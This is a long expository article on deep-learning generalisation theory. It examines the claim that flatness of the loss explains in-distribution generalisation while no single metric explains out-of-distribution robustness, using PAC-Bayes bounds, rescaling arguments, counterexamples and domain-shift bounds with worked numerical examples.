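# Why no single property explains out-of-distribution robustness, while one may explain in-distribution generalisation

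## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Generalisation is how well a trained machine-learning model performs on data outside its training set. Most research on what explains it concerns neural networks that classify images. Such a network is a function that turns an image into a label, using a very large number of adjustable parameters called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the network labels its training images wrongly. Training can bring a large network's loss close to zero, but two networks with near-zero loss may still perform quite differently on new images. Researchers have therefore looked for another measurable property of a trained network that predicts how well it will perform on them.

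Whether a single property explains how well a model generalises may depend on where the new images come from. In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the training data, which means they have the same sources and were gathered and filtered in the same way. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different distribution. A particular difference from the training distribution, such as added noise, is called a distribution shift. OOD robustness is how well a model maintains its accuracy under such shifts.

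In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) compared pruned, augmented and CLIP models using image frequencies. They concluded that no single metric, including accuracy on in-distribution (ID) data, explains out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness, and inferred that it must be analysed with several metrics. For ID data, by contrast, they wrote that "a single property such as model flatness can reasonably explain generalization performance".

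Their eight metrics were ID accuracy, the sensitivity of a network's outputs to small changes in the input, and six numbers that track how predictions change along a path from one image towards another. None of these measures flatness. For the ID half they cite *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019), which used training sweeps to rank models on the original distribution and found that measures related to flatness did best overall. The contrast therefore combines two studies with different models and metrics, and leaves open whether flatness would also fail under a shift.

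The two halves of the claim also set different standards. Flatness only has to explain ID generalisation "reasonably". For OOD robustness, the abstract of the published paper by Fridovich-Keil and colleagues rules out only a metric that is consistently the *best* explanation. That statement would still be true if one metric came second on every shift and predicted well on all of them. Their preprint also ruled out a metric that is consistently a strong explanation, which is a much bigger claim, but they dropped those words before publication.

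### The test sets

Two collections of labelled photographs supply most of the training data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frog and truck. ImageNet has more than a million training images in 1,000 classes, and researchers generally use its 50,000 validation images as the test set. Four further test sets provide the shifts that matter most here:

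- ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made by applying 15 kinds of corruption (noise, blur, fog, JPEG compression and so on) to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity.
- CIFAR-10-C, their version of the same thing for the CIFAR-10 test images.
- CIFAR-10.1, about 2,000 new images that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, picked from the larger pool behind CIFAR-10, following the original procedure as closely as they could.
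- ImageNetV2, 10,000 new images that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected by repeating the ImageNet procedure.

The two sets whose names end in -C are synthetic corruptions, made by altering existing images. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are natural shifts, made up of unaltered photographs. Their makers were trying to avoid a shift, but the accuracy of two widely used kinds of network, VGG and ResNet, fell from about 93% on the CIFAR-10 test set to about 85% on CIFAR-10.1. Chance variation in a sample of 2,000 images accounts for only about one point either way. Recht and colleagues attribute the drops mainly to slightly harder images.

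Whether a test set is OOD depends on what the model trained on. Blurred photographs are OOD for a network trained only on clean ImageNet images, but not for one trained on hundreds of millions of images scraped from the web, many of them already blurred. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports close matches for ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION-400M, a web-scale dataset, and argues that most of these corruptions are no longer OOD for models trained at that scale. CLIP, a family of networks pretrained on a very large and varied collection of images, may therefore score highly on ImageNet-C because it is robust or because its training data already contained the corruptions.

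### Gaps and measures

The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy. With a shifted test set, one can also measure the gap from training accuracy to shifted accuracy, or from original test accuracy to shifted accuracy. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) computes both. Suppose a network gets 100% on its training images, 93% on the original test set and 85% on a shifted one. Its in-distribution (ID) gap is 7 points, its gap from training to shifted data is 15 points, and its drop from the original test set to the shifted one is 8 points.

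A model can have a small gap and still perform poorly. A network with 60% training accuracy and 58% shifted accuracy, for example, has a gap of only 2 points. Nakai and colleagues warn that picking the model with the smallest gap can favour one with lower accuracy everywhere. Jiang and colleagues limit this problem by training every network to the same training loss before they compare gaps. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues relate their metrics to shifted accuracy rather than to a gap, so the two halves of the claim also concern different outcomes.

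A generalisation measure is a number computed from a trained model and its training data to predict performance on new data. Examples are the number of weights and the sum of their squares. Jiang and colleagues call this a "complexity measure" and exclude anything computed from held-out images. ID accuracy is computed on a labelled test set, so it is not a generalisation measure, but Fridovich-Keil and colleagues use "metric" in a wider sense that includes it.

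### Flatness

Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. A flat solution has low sharpness. A network with a single weight w shows the idea. Let its training loss be

L = a·w²/2

where a is a positive constant. The loss is lowest, at zero, when w = 0. Now move the weight by 0.1. If a = 2, the loss rises to 2 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.01. If a = 200, it rises to 1. Both networks have a perfect training loss at the minimum, so the training loss cannot tell them apart, and sharpness can.

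The usual intuition is that flatness matters because the loss on new data is a slightly shifted copy of the loss on the training data. If the shift is 0.1, the loss rises by 0.01 at the flat solution and by 1 at the sharp one.

A real network has millions of weights that can change in any combination, so researchers have to choose which changes to consider when measuring flatness. Some measure the largest rise in loss within a small radius of the minimum, and others measure the average rise under random changes. A third measure is the curvature in the steepest direction, which equals a in the one-weight example. These measures may rank networks differently, and "flatness explains generalisation" is a slightly different claim for each.

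*Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) traces the idea to a 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. It came back in 2017, when Keskar and colleagues reported that training with large batches (many examples per weight update) led to sharper minima and worse test error.

### Effective robustness

Models that do better on in-distribution data usually do better on shifted data too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted accuracy on shifted data against in-distribution accuracy for many models and found that the points fall close to a line on many shifts. A model will therefore often look more robust merely because its in-distribution accuracy is higher.

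In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) define effective robustness as a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy that a trend line predicts from its in-distribution accuracy. They fit the line to models trained without any special effort to make them robust.

In a hypothetical example, the trend line predicts 67% accuracy on the shifted data for a model with 80% ID accuracy, and 79% for a model with 90%. Model A has 80% ID accuracy and gets 70% on the shifted data, so its effective robustness is +3 points. Model B has 90% ID accuracy and gets 77%, so its effective robustness is −2 points. Model B is still more accurate on the shifted data, but it has no robustness beyond what its ID accuracy predicts. A change in training can also raise effective robustness while lowering both accuracies, so Taori and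 colleagues also check whether shifted accuracy itself went up.

### Kendall's tau and R-squared

Two statistics do most of the work of scoring a measure. Kendall's tau looks only at order. Take every pair of models and ask whether the one with the higher value of the measure also has the larger gap. Then

tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / (all pairs)

which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order. The following numbers are invented:

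| Model | Sharpness | Gap on original test set (points) | Gap on noisy test set (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 4 | 29 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 27 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 28 |
| D | 4 | 9 | 24 |

Four models make six pairs. On the original test set, sharpness ranks five pairs correctly and reverses only B and C, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. On the noisy test set, it ranks only B and C correctly, so tau is about −0.67.

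R-squared is the share of the variation in an outcome that a fitted straight line accounts for, from 0 to 1. In the table, a line through sharpness and the original gap has an R-squared of 0.70. A line through sharpness and the noisy gap has the same R-squared, but slopes downwards. R-squared doesn't show whether the line slopes up or down, so a high value of a measure can go with a larger gap on one test set and a smaller gap on another while R-squared stays the same. The tables of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues give the slope beside each R-squared, and both are needed to interpret a result.

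The R-squared values in those tables measure how well each metric predicts shifted accuracy, not effective robustness. Any metric that closely follows ID accuracy will have a high R-squared wherever ID accuracy does, but it may not help explain why some models lie above the trend line.

### What "explain" can mean

In the weakest sense, a property explains generalisation if it puts a given collection of models in roughly the right order. Tau and R-squared test this, but the result depends heavily on the collection. For example, if the networks differ mostly in depth and deeper ones happen to have smaller generalisation gaps, any number that falls with depth will score well.

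*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) sets a stricter test, in which a measure must predict the effect of every change of setting within a stated range (network width and depth, learning rate, amount of training data). The paper scores a measure by its worst result instead of its average, because averaging hides the cases that show where a theory fails. A measure that is right about nine kinds of change and always wrong about the tenth has a good average but fails this test.

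Zhang and Louis give an example of such a break using the path norm, a measure calculated from the sizes of the weights along the paths through a network. They trained a ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing and swapped one standard optimiser for another at the same learning rate. The path norm, which had started at about 100,000 with the first optimiser, was near 0.1 with the second, but the test error barely changed.

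On the strongest reading, the claim is causal, meaning that changing the property itself changes generalisation. Ranking models by the property cannot establish this. Jiang and colleagues explain the problem using a training setting such as batch size. A smaller batch might make the network flatter, and the flatness might then shrink the generalisation gap. Or the smaller batch might flatten the network and shrink the gap separately, without the flatness affecting the gap. Sharpness and the gap would rise and fall together in both cases.

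Dziugaite and colleagues give an example of a quantity that can predict error without causing it. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, placed as far as possible from the nearest examples. One valid bound on its error uses the length of its weight vector, but that length is informative only because of how training produces it. Multiplying the trained weights by ten makes the length ten times greater but doesn't move the boundary, so every label and the error stay the same.

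Neither half of the claim rests on causal evidence. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues call their own experiments "correlational rather than causal", and Jiang and colleagues describe their main score as only a small step towards causes. The evidence can therefore support only claims about prediction, and the two halves are judged by different standards. A metric fails as an OOD predictor if it does badly on some of many shifts, whereas flatness is regarded as a good ID predictor because of its average performance across training settings, with no shift involved. A fair comparison would test the same measures on the same networks, both in and out of distribution. Nakai and colleagues do this for CIFAR-10 and its corrupted versions, and they argue against relying on any one measure for both.

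## What theory proves about flatness and error on the same distribution

Comparing trained networks can show that flat ones tend to do better on new data, but not why. The usual intuition relies on the loss on new data being a copy of the training loss shifted sideways, an assumption that Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023) point out is unjustified in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*. If the two losses differ in some other way, the flat solution may have the larger gap between them. Two other arguments are more careful. One is about how many bits it takes to write down the weights, and the other uses a family of theorems known as PAC-Bayes bounds.

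### Description length

In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, a forerunner of their 1997 paper, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber choose a tolerable level of training error. They then fit the largest box around the trained weights in which the error stays below that level everywhere. If the box is wide, one can round the weights heavily without pushing the error above that level. The number of bits needed to describe the network is the sum, over all the weights, of −log(half the box's width along that weight).

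For a network with one weight w and training loss a·w²/2, a loss tolerance of 0.01 lets the weight move 0.1 either side of the minimum if a = 2, but only 0.01 if a = 200. Describing the weight to that precision takes about 3.3 bits for the flat solution and 6.6 for the sharp one. According to the minimum description length principle, of two models that fit equally well, the one with the shorter description should do better on new data.

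The argument needs two assumptions about the task. First, every minimum of the training error lies close to weights that would be highly probable after training on all existing data, not just the training set. Second, the peaks of probability around those weights are not sharp, so the task has good solutions that don't need precise weights. Measuring a trained network's flatness cannot confirm either assumption.

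### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound is a guarantee about a randomised network, which draws its weights from a probability distribution Q every time someone uses it. Q may depend on the training data. A second distribution over weights, the prior P, may not. Lyu, Li and Arora (2022), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, use a standard version of the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

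E_Q[L] ≤ E_Q[L_S] + M·√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) )

where

- L is the expected loss on new data from the training distribution, and L_S is the average loss on the n training examples;
- E_Q is the average over weights drawn from Q;
- M is the largest value the loss can take;
- KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if Q and P are the same and grows as they move apart;
- δ is the chance of an unlucky training set for which the inequality fails.

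Sharpness enters through the choice of Q. Let Q be the trained weights w plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Then E_Q[L_S] is the training loss at w plus the average-case sharpness, which is the average rise in training loss that the noise causes. If P is a Gaussian with the same standard deviation around the starting weights w₀, the divergence is ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²), where ‖w − w₀‖ is the distance the weights have moved. More noise therefore lowers the divergence but raises the sharpness term, and a flat solution can take more noise before its training loss rises.

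Suppose, for example, that n = 50,000, δ = 0.05, M = 1 and the squared distance is 100. A flat solution that tolerates noise of σ = 0.1 has a divergence of 5,000, and the square-root term is about 0.22. A sharp solution that tolerates only σ = 0.01 has a divergence of 500,000 and a square-root term of about 2.2, which makes the bound uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1.

The bound applies to the noisy network, not to w itself. To extend it to w, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, assume that adding noise to the weights does not lower the loss on new data. They expect this to hold at the end of training but not for arbitrary weights. The sharp solution in the example has no guarantee of low error, but its error may still be low, because an upper bound only limits how high the error can be.

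The bound also depends on how far a solution is from the starting weights, so two equally flat solutions at different distances have different guarantees. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, conclude that sharpness alone is not enough to ensure generalisation and must be combined with the size of the weights. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, also use two measures but don't fix a formula for combining them. They predict only that a network with both lower sharpness and lower complexity than another will have the smaller generalisation gap, and make no prediction where the two measures disagree. With well-chosen measures, this works in many of their settings, though some remain only partly explained. If this is right, the theory favours explaining ID generalisation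 with two properties rather than one.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that one can change the sharpness of a network without changing anything it computes. A network with two weights is enough to see this. Let

f(x) = u·v·x

and train it on one example, x = 1 with label 1, using the loss (uv − 1)²/2. The loss is zero whenever uv = 1. At such a point, the curvature is v² in the direction of u and u² in the direction of v, and the sum of the two, a common measure of sharpness, is u² + v². (The curvature in the steepest direction is also u² + v² here.)

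The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give f(x) = x, so they have the same error on any data. But u² + v² is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second. Adding 0.1 to v raises the loss to 0.005 in the first case and to 0.5 in the second.

The weights of real networks can be rescaled in the same way if the networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 doesn't change the outputs. Dinh and colleagues prove that, for a network with one hidden layer, such rescaling can make the steepest curvature at almost any minimum arbitrarily large. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region, as in the description-length argument, doesn't help, because that volume is infinite at every minimum where neither layer is all zeros. By this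 measure, all those minima are equally flat. In the example, the region where uv lies between 0.9 and 1.1 extends infinitely along both axes.

The PAC-Bayes theorem still holds under this rescaling, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence does not change when Q and P are rescaled together. But with equal noise on every weight and a fixed prior, the bound may be much looser for (10, 0.1) than for (1, 1), although the function is the same and the bound is true in both cases.

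Rescaling can make any solution arbitrarily sharp, but there is a limit to how flat it can make one. In the example, u² + v² is never less than 2|uv|, so no pair of weights that computes f(x) = x has a sharpness below 2.

### Adaptive sharpness and relative flatness

One way to remove the problem is to scale each weight's change to the size of that weight. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, use two versions of this adaptive sharpness, with a radius ρ that sets how large the changes are:

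- average-case: the mean of L_S(w + ε) − L_S(w), where each εᵢ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ·|wᵢ|;
- worst-case: the largest value of L_S(w + ε) − L_S(w) among changes for which the vector of ratios εᵢ/|wᵢ| has length at most ρ.

Increasing both weights in the example by 10% turns (1, 1) into (1.1, 1.1) and (10, 0.1) into (11, 0.11). The product is 1.21 for both pairs, so the loss rises by the same amount. For small changes, measuring each change relative to the size of its weight multiplies the curvature in that direction by the square of the weight. The sum of the curvatures is then u²v² + v²u², which is 2 for both pairs.

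Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. Once a network labels every training image correctly, multiplying its last layer by a large number leaves the labels unchanged but moves both the usual classification loss and its adaptive sharpness towards zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also compute a version that first rescales the outputs to a standard size.

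Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, define a different measure for a single layer of a network. If w_s is the row of weights leading into unit s of the layer, and H_{s,t} is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the rows s and t, relative flatness is

κ = Σ_{s,t} ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ · Tr(H_{s,t})

where ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ is the inner product of the two rows and Tr is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. Despite its name, a low value means a flat solution. For the layer v in the example, κ is v²·u², or 1 for both pairs of weights.

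Petzka and colleagues also work out when flatness should matter. They split the generalisation gap into the error from approximating the whole distribution with small neighbourhoods around the training points, and how much the loss changes inside those neighbourhoods. Flatness can measure this change in loss because a layer multiplies its weights by its inputs (the features), so a small proportional change to the features has the same effect on the output as a matching change to the weights.

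This only works if the true label stays the same throughout each neighbourhood, because flatness compares the changed output with the original label. Petzka and colleagues tested this by varying the distance between two classes in synthetic data. As labels changed more often near training points, the correlation between relative flatness and the gap weakened until it disappeared.

For photographs the condition is plausible, since a slightly altered picture of a frog still shows a frog. But the general bound from Petzka and colleagues is weak. It scales as n^(−2/(4 + m)), where n is the number of training examples and m is the number of features. With 50,000 examples and 100 features that factor is about 0.81, and a hundred times more data would lower it only to 0.74. The bound covers every reasonably smooth distribution, though, and they expect the real gap to be much smaller.

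Chen and colleagues reach a similar view of flatness by proving that low sharpness limits how much a network's outputs can change when its inputs change slightly. Their proof covers networks that fit their training data almost exactly under a squared loss, and the limit also depends on the size of the weights and inputs. Flatness therefore means that a network's outputs are stable near the training images, but whether those outputs are correct depends on the data.

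### A network where the right measure depends on the data

Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example that can be calculated in full. A diagonal linear network predicts a number from d inputs using coefficients βᵢ = uᵢ·vᵢ, each the product of two weights. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have the same scale, and the network fits its training data exactly, each pair of weights behaves like the network f(x) = uvx, with curvature vᵢ² in the direction of uᵢ and uᵢ² in the direction of vᵢ.

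Instead of scaling each change to the weight itself, they choose a scaling that balances the two weights in a pair. It multiplies the curvature for uᵢ by |uᵢ|/|vᵢ| and the curvature for vᵢ by |vᵢ|/|uᵢ|. Both curvatures become |uᵢvᵢ| = |βᵢ|. For small changes, and leaving out the factor ρ², average-case sharpness is half the sum of all the curvatures:

½·Σ(|βᵢ| + |βᵢ|) = Σ|βᵢ|

The worst-case change goes entirely into the pair with the largest coefficient, so worst-case sharpness is max|βᵢ|. Neither number changes if one multiplies uᵢ by some factor and divides vᵢ by it. But they can rank two solutions in opposite orders:

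| Coefficients | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 |

The first solution is flatter than the second by the average-case measure but sharper by the worst-case measure. If the true solution is sparse, meaning that most of its coefficients are zero, a small sum of absolute coefficients suggests low error, so the average-case measure tracks the error. If the true solution is dense, with weight spread over many inputs, the worst-case measure is the better guide. The standard definition scales by the weights themselves, which changes the two measures to Σβᵢ² and max βᵢ². The average-case measure is then 1 for both solutions and can't distinguish them.

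The formulas are exact only if there are at least as many training examples as coefficients, in which case the data allow just one solution. To check the more interesting case, with fewer examples and many solutions, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such networks with 200 coefficients each on a task where 90% of the true coefficients were zero. The sum of absolute coefficients stayed close to the average-case measure, and the best correlation between sharpness and test loss was about 0.8. The average-case and worst-case measures could move in opposite directions.

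Nothing in the weights or in the shape of the training loss reveals whether the true solution is sparse. Someone who wants to use flatness as a predictor has to know this about the data beforehand, and for photographs and large networks nobody knows what the equivalent of sparsity is. (In the same paper, adaptive sharpness predicted test error poorly for large image classifiers.)

### Limits on any bound

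*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no measure can give a uniformly tight bound for overparameterised models, meaning one that is close to the true error for every training algorithm and every distribution. These models are so flexible that the training data cannot determine which of many solutions is right.

The proof uses a fixed collection of images, a training set containing half of them, and a class of networks that can fit any labelling of the collection. Some network in the class fits all the training labels. If its labels for the unseen images are also correct, its error over the whole collection is 0. If the true labels of the unseen images are instead random, it gets about half of them wrong, and its error is about 1/4. The weights and the training set are the same in both cases, so any measure calculated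 from them has the same value in both, and its estimate of the error must be off by at least about 1/8 in one of them.

Gastpar and colleagues prove that this is common. Suppose a class of networks can produce every possible labelling of d inputs, and the training set has at most d/2 examples. Then an estimator that is accurate for a set of very simple algorithms that stick to a fixed answer must be wrong by at least about 1/8 on roughly half of all combinations of algorithm and distribution.

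Letting the bound also depend on the training algorithm doesn't remove the problem. If an algorithm learns some distributions well, no bound can be tight for it on all distributions. In one example with 11 possible labels, no estimator can come within 0.45 of the true error more than about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

It is debatable whether these theorems cover flatness. Gastpar and colleagues think they apply to PAC-Bayes and sharpness bounds for large networks, but accept that others may reasonably disagree. They also suggest that sharpness might be a good estimator for one training method, stochastic gradient descent from random starting weights. The theorems concern estimates of the error across all distributions, so a measure could still correctly rank networks trained on a single dataset, such as CIFAR-10. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing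 a bound name the distributions it is for or make explicit assumptions about the algorithm.

### A flat solution that fails

Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, construct a problem where a perfectly flat solution generalises badly and a sharp one generalises perfectly. The loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no misleading local minima), and its slope never changes abruptly. These conditions are among the most favourable in learning theory.

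Each example z is a random string of 2ⁿ zeros and ones, where n is again the number of training examples. There is one weight for each position in the string and one extra weight, b. The loss is

½ · max(0, √(Σ zᵢwᵢ² + b²) − r)²

where r is a number up to ½. With so many positions, there is a better than even chance that at least one of them is zero in every training example. Put a weight of 1 on that position and zero everywhere else. The training loss is zero and stays at zero for any change to the weights of length up to r. But half of all new examples have a one in that position, so the average loss on new data is (1 − r)²/4, or 0.0625 if r = ½.

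Another solution has b = r and all other weights equal to zero. The training loss is again zero, but it rises as soon as b grows, so this solution is sharp. Its loss on new data is also zero, because b does not depend on the string. Adaptive sharpness also ranks the two solutions in the wrong order, because the flat solution has only one non-zero weight, and changing that weight in proportion to its size does not affect the training loss.

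Schliserman and colleagues stress that this is a worst case. The construction needs 1,025 weights for 10 training examples and more than 10³⁰ for 100. The same problem has flat solutions that work perfectly, such as setting every weight to zero. They also prove related results for training methods that seek flat regions. One of these methods, sharpness-aware minimisation, can end at a poor solution on problems where ordinary gradient descent does well. The construction rules out a theorem that every flat solution generalises, even one limited to convex losses, but it does not rule out a theorem that assumes more about the data.

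### The flattest solutions of multi-index models

*Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) proves a theorem of that sort for two-layer networks that fit the training data exactly. The networks learn a multi-index model, in which the label depends on only a few directions in the input, however many dimensions the input has. The paper measures sharpness by the sum of the curvatures in all weight directions.

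To deal with rescaling, they take, for each network, the lowest sharpness that any rescaling of its units can reach. For ReLU networks whose first-layer weight vectors have length one, this is roughly √d·Σ|aⱼ|, where d is the number of input dimensions and the aⱼ are the second-layer weights. It corresponds to the minimum 2|uv| in the two-weight example.

Their first result concerns networks that do badly on new data because their first-layer weights point away from the directions that matter. Rescaling cannot bring these networks close to the flattest possible solution. With ReLUs and n training examples, their sharpness is at least of the order of √n times the minimum. For 10,000 examples, that is a factor of about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

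The second result is that *all* of the flattest solutions do well on new data. It needs stronger assumptions:

- the inputs are Gaussian, and there are as many training examples as input dimensions;
- the label is a sum of functions that each depend on one direction;
- the network has at least twice as many hidden units as training examples, with ReLUs or similar activations;
- a network of the same kind can reproduce the true function almost exactly, and the labels contain very little noise.

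The last assumption is severe. With 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units, the approximation error and the noise must both be on the order of 0.0006 or less, while the labels have a typical size of about 1. If they only just meet this condition, the loss on new data may also fall slowly as the training set grows.

The theorem doesn't contradict the convex counterexample, because the two assume different data. Vardhan and colleagues note that the counterexample needs a coordinate that is zero in every training example, which practically never happens with Gaussian inputs. They also object that its loss is artificial and doesn't correspond to a real regression or classification task. Their setting is more natural but still very different from a deep network that classifies photographs.

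The theorem covers only solutions within a constant factor of the lowest possible sharpness. If one network is 50 times sharper than the minimum and another 100 times, the theorem gives no reason to expect the first to do better. It also doesn't establish that training finds the solutions it covers.

### What a theorem would have to show

None of the results above establishes flatness as the explanation of ID generalisation. To do so, a theorem would have to prove, for the networks people actually train, that the flatter of two networks that fit the training data has the lower error on new data. No second quantity, such as the distance from the starting weights, could reverse that order. The measure of flatness would have to give the same value to any two networks that compute the same function. Someone would also have to be able to check the theorem's assumptions about the data on a set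 of photographs, without knowing the true solution in advance.

Even with such a theorem, flatness might be a symptom of good generalisation rather than its cause. In the analysis by Petzka and colleagues, the gap is small because the network's answers stay correct near each training point, and flatness is a convenient measure of this when labels do not change nearby. To show that flatness is the cause, one would have to prove that lowering sharpness lowers the error even when nothing else about the function improves. This is false for ordinary sharpness, as the rescaling example shows. Going from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1) makes the network about 50 times flatter but leaves every prediction the same.

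## Why error under a shift depends on the shift as well as the model

The theorems about flatness cover new data from the training distribution. If the distribution changes, a model's error also depends on how it changed, and the better of two models can become the worse one. Linear regression with two features is enough to show this.

### A two-feature example

Suppose the label is a weighted sum of two independent features plus some noise. The features have mean zero and variances v₁ and v₂, and a trained model's two coefficients are off by e₁ and e₂. Its average squared error, beyond the noise that no model can predict, is

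excess error = v₁·e₁² + v₂·e₂²

Model A has coefficient errors of 0.1 on the first feature and 0.5 on the second, and model B has errors of 0.4 and 0.1. Both features have a variance of 1 in the training distribution.

| Variances (v₁, v₂) | Excess error of A | Excess error of B | Better model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1), no shift | 0.26 | 0.17 | B |
| (4, 1) | 0.29 | 0.65 | A |
| (1, 4) | 1.01 | 0.20 | B |

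The models are the same in every row, so any number computed from them alone ranks them the same way throughout. That ranking is wrong for at least one of the two shifts. Even ID error, which is lower for B, gives the wrong ranking for the (4, 1) shift.

Flatness is the same for A and B, because the curvature of the squared loss in linear regression depends only on the inputs. Relative flatness can differ, because it also depends on the size of the weights. If the true coefficients are (1, 1), B has the smaller weights and counts as flatter when both models overshoot, while A does when both undershoot. But the excess errors in the table are the same in either case, and the ranking by relative flatness still can't change with the shift.

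We could predict a model's error under any change of variances from two numbers, e₁² and e₂², but only if we also knew the new variances.

This is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule that links them to labels does not. In label shift, the classes become more or less common while the inputs within each class stay the same. In concept shift, the rule itself changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns that people often name a shift without checking their assumption about which part stays the same.

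### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound a classifier's error on a shifted distribution. They call the training distribution the source, S, and the shifted one the target, T. For every model h in a class of two-way classifiers,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ

where ε_T(h) is the model's error on the target. The terms on the right need different information about the target:

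| Term | Meaning | Data needed from the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ε_S(h) | the model's error on the source | none |
| d(S, T) | twice the largest change, over all pairs of models in the class, in how often the pair disagrees when the inputs come from T instead of S | unlabelled inputs |
| λ | the lowest sum of source and target error that any one model in the class can reach | labelled examples |

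If the source error is 5%, the divergence d is 0.3 and λ is 4%, the target error is at most 5 + 15 + 4 = 24%. A large λ means no model in the class does well on both distributions, so training on the source alone is unlikely to produce a good target model.

Only the source error depends on the model, since the divergence and λ are the same for every model in the class. The bound is therefore lower for the model with the lower ID error, whatever the shift. The ranking of two classifiers by target error can still change with the shift, as it did for A and B, because the bound sets only an upper limit on each one's target error.

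The bound is also very loose for neural networks. Estimating d from m unlabelled inputs per distribution adds a term of

4·√( (2D·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m )

where D is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, and δ is again the chance that the bound fails. With D = 1,000, a million inputs from each distribution and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 0.68. Large networks have a far higher VC dimension.

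It would be convenient to drop λ and rely on unlabelled target data, but the same unlabelled data can go with very different errors. Take an invented hospital where half the patients are ill. A test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, and a classifier calls everyone with a positive test ill. It is wrong about 20% of patients. At a second hospital, 84% of patients test positive. There are at least two possible explanations:

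- Covariate shift: a positive or negative result means the same as before, so 75% of those who test positive are ill, as are 12.5% of those who test negative. The classifier is wrong about 23% of patients.
- Label shift: the test works as before, but 90% of the patients are now ill. The classifier is wrong about 12%.

The classifier, its training data and the unlabelled data from the second hospital are identical in both cases. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that no method can estimate target accuracy from labelled source data and unlabelled target data without assumptions about the shift. A measure such as flatness relies on even less information, because it uses no target data.

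### A bound that includes sharpness

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, derive an OOD bound in which flatness does appear. They divide the space of all labelled examples into K cells. Let r be the most that a model's loss can differ between a training example and any other example in its cell. With probability at least 1 − δ,

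L_T ≤ L_S + M·d_K + 2r + 3M·√( (2K·ln 2 + 2·ln(2/δ)) / n )

where L_T is the expected loss on the target, L_S is the average training loss and M is the largest possible loss. The distance d_K compares the share of the n training examples in each cell with the share of n target examples in it, and adds up the absolute differences over all cells.

Zou and colleagues prove that sharpness limits r, which is at most a multiple of the relative flatness κ plus a constant. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, where the first-layer weights are random and fixed and only the output weights are trained. It also requires that, within each cell, the curvature of the loss changes smoothly with the input and the training example with the highest loss lies close to a minimum of the loss. The bound then holds with some probability over the random weights.

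So a flat network has a small r, and its loss barely changes when a shift moves examples within their cells. The rest of the shift is measured by d_K, the total change in the cells' shares of examples. Suppose three cells hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the training examples. If a slight blur changes the shares to 45%, 30% and 25%, d_K is 0.1. If heavy noise changes them to 10%, 10% and 80%, d_K is 1.2 and the bound is above M, the largest possible loss, however flat the network is. Computing d_K requires labelled target examples, because the cells divide inputs and labels together.

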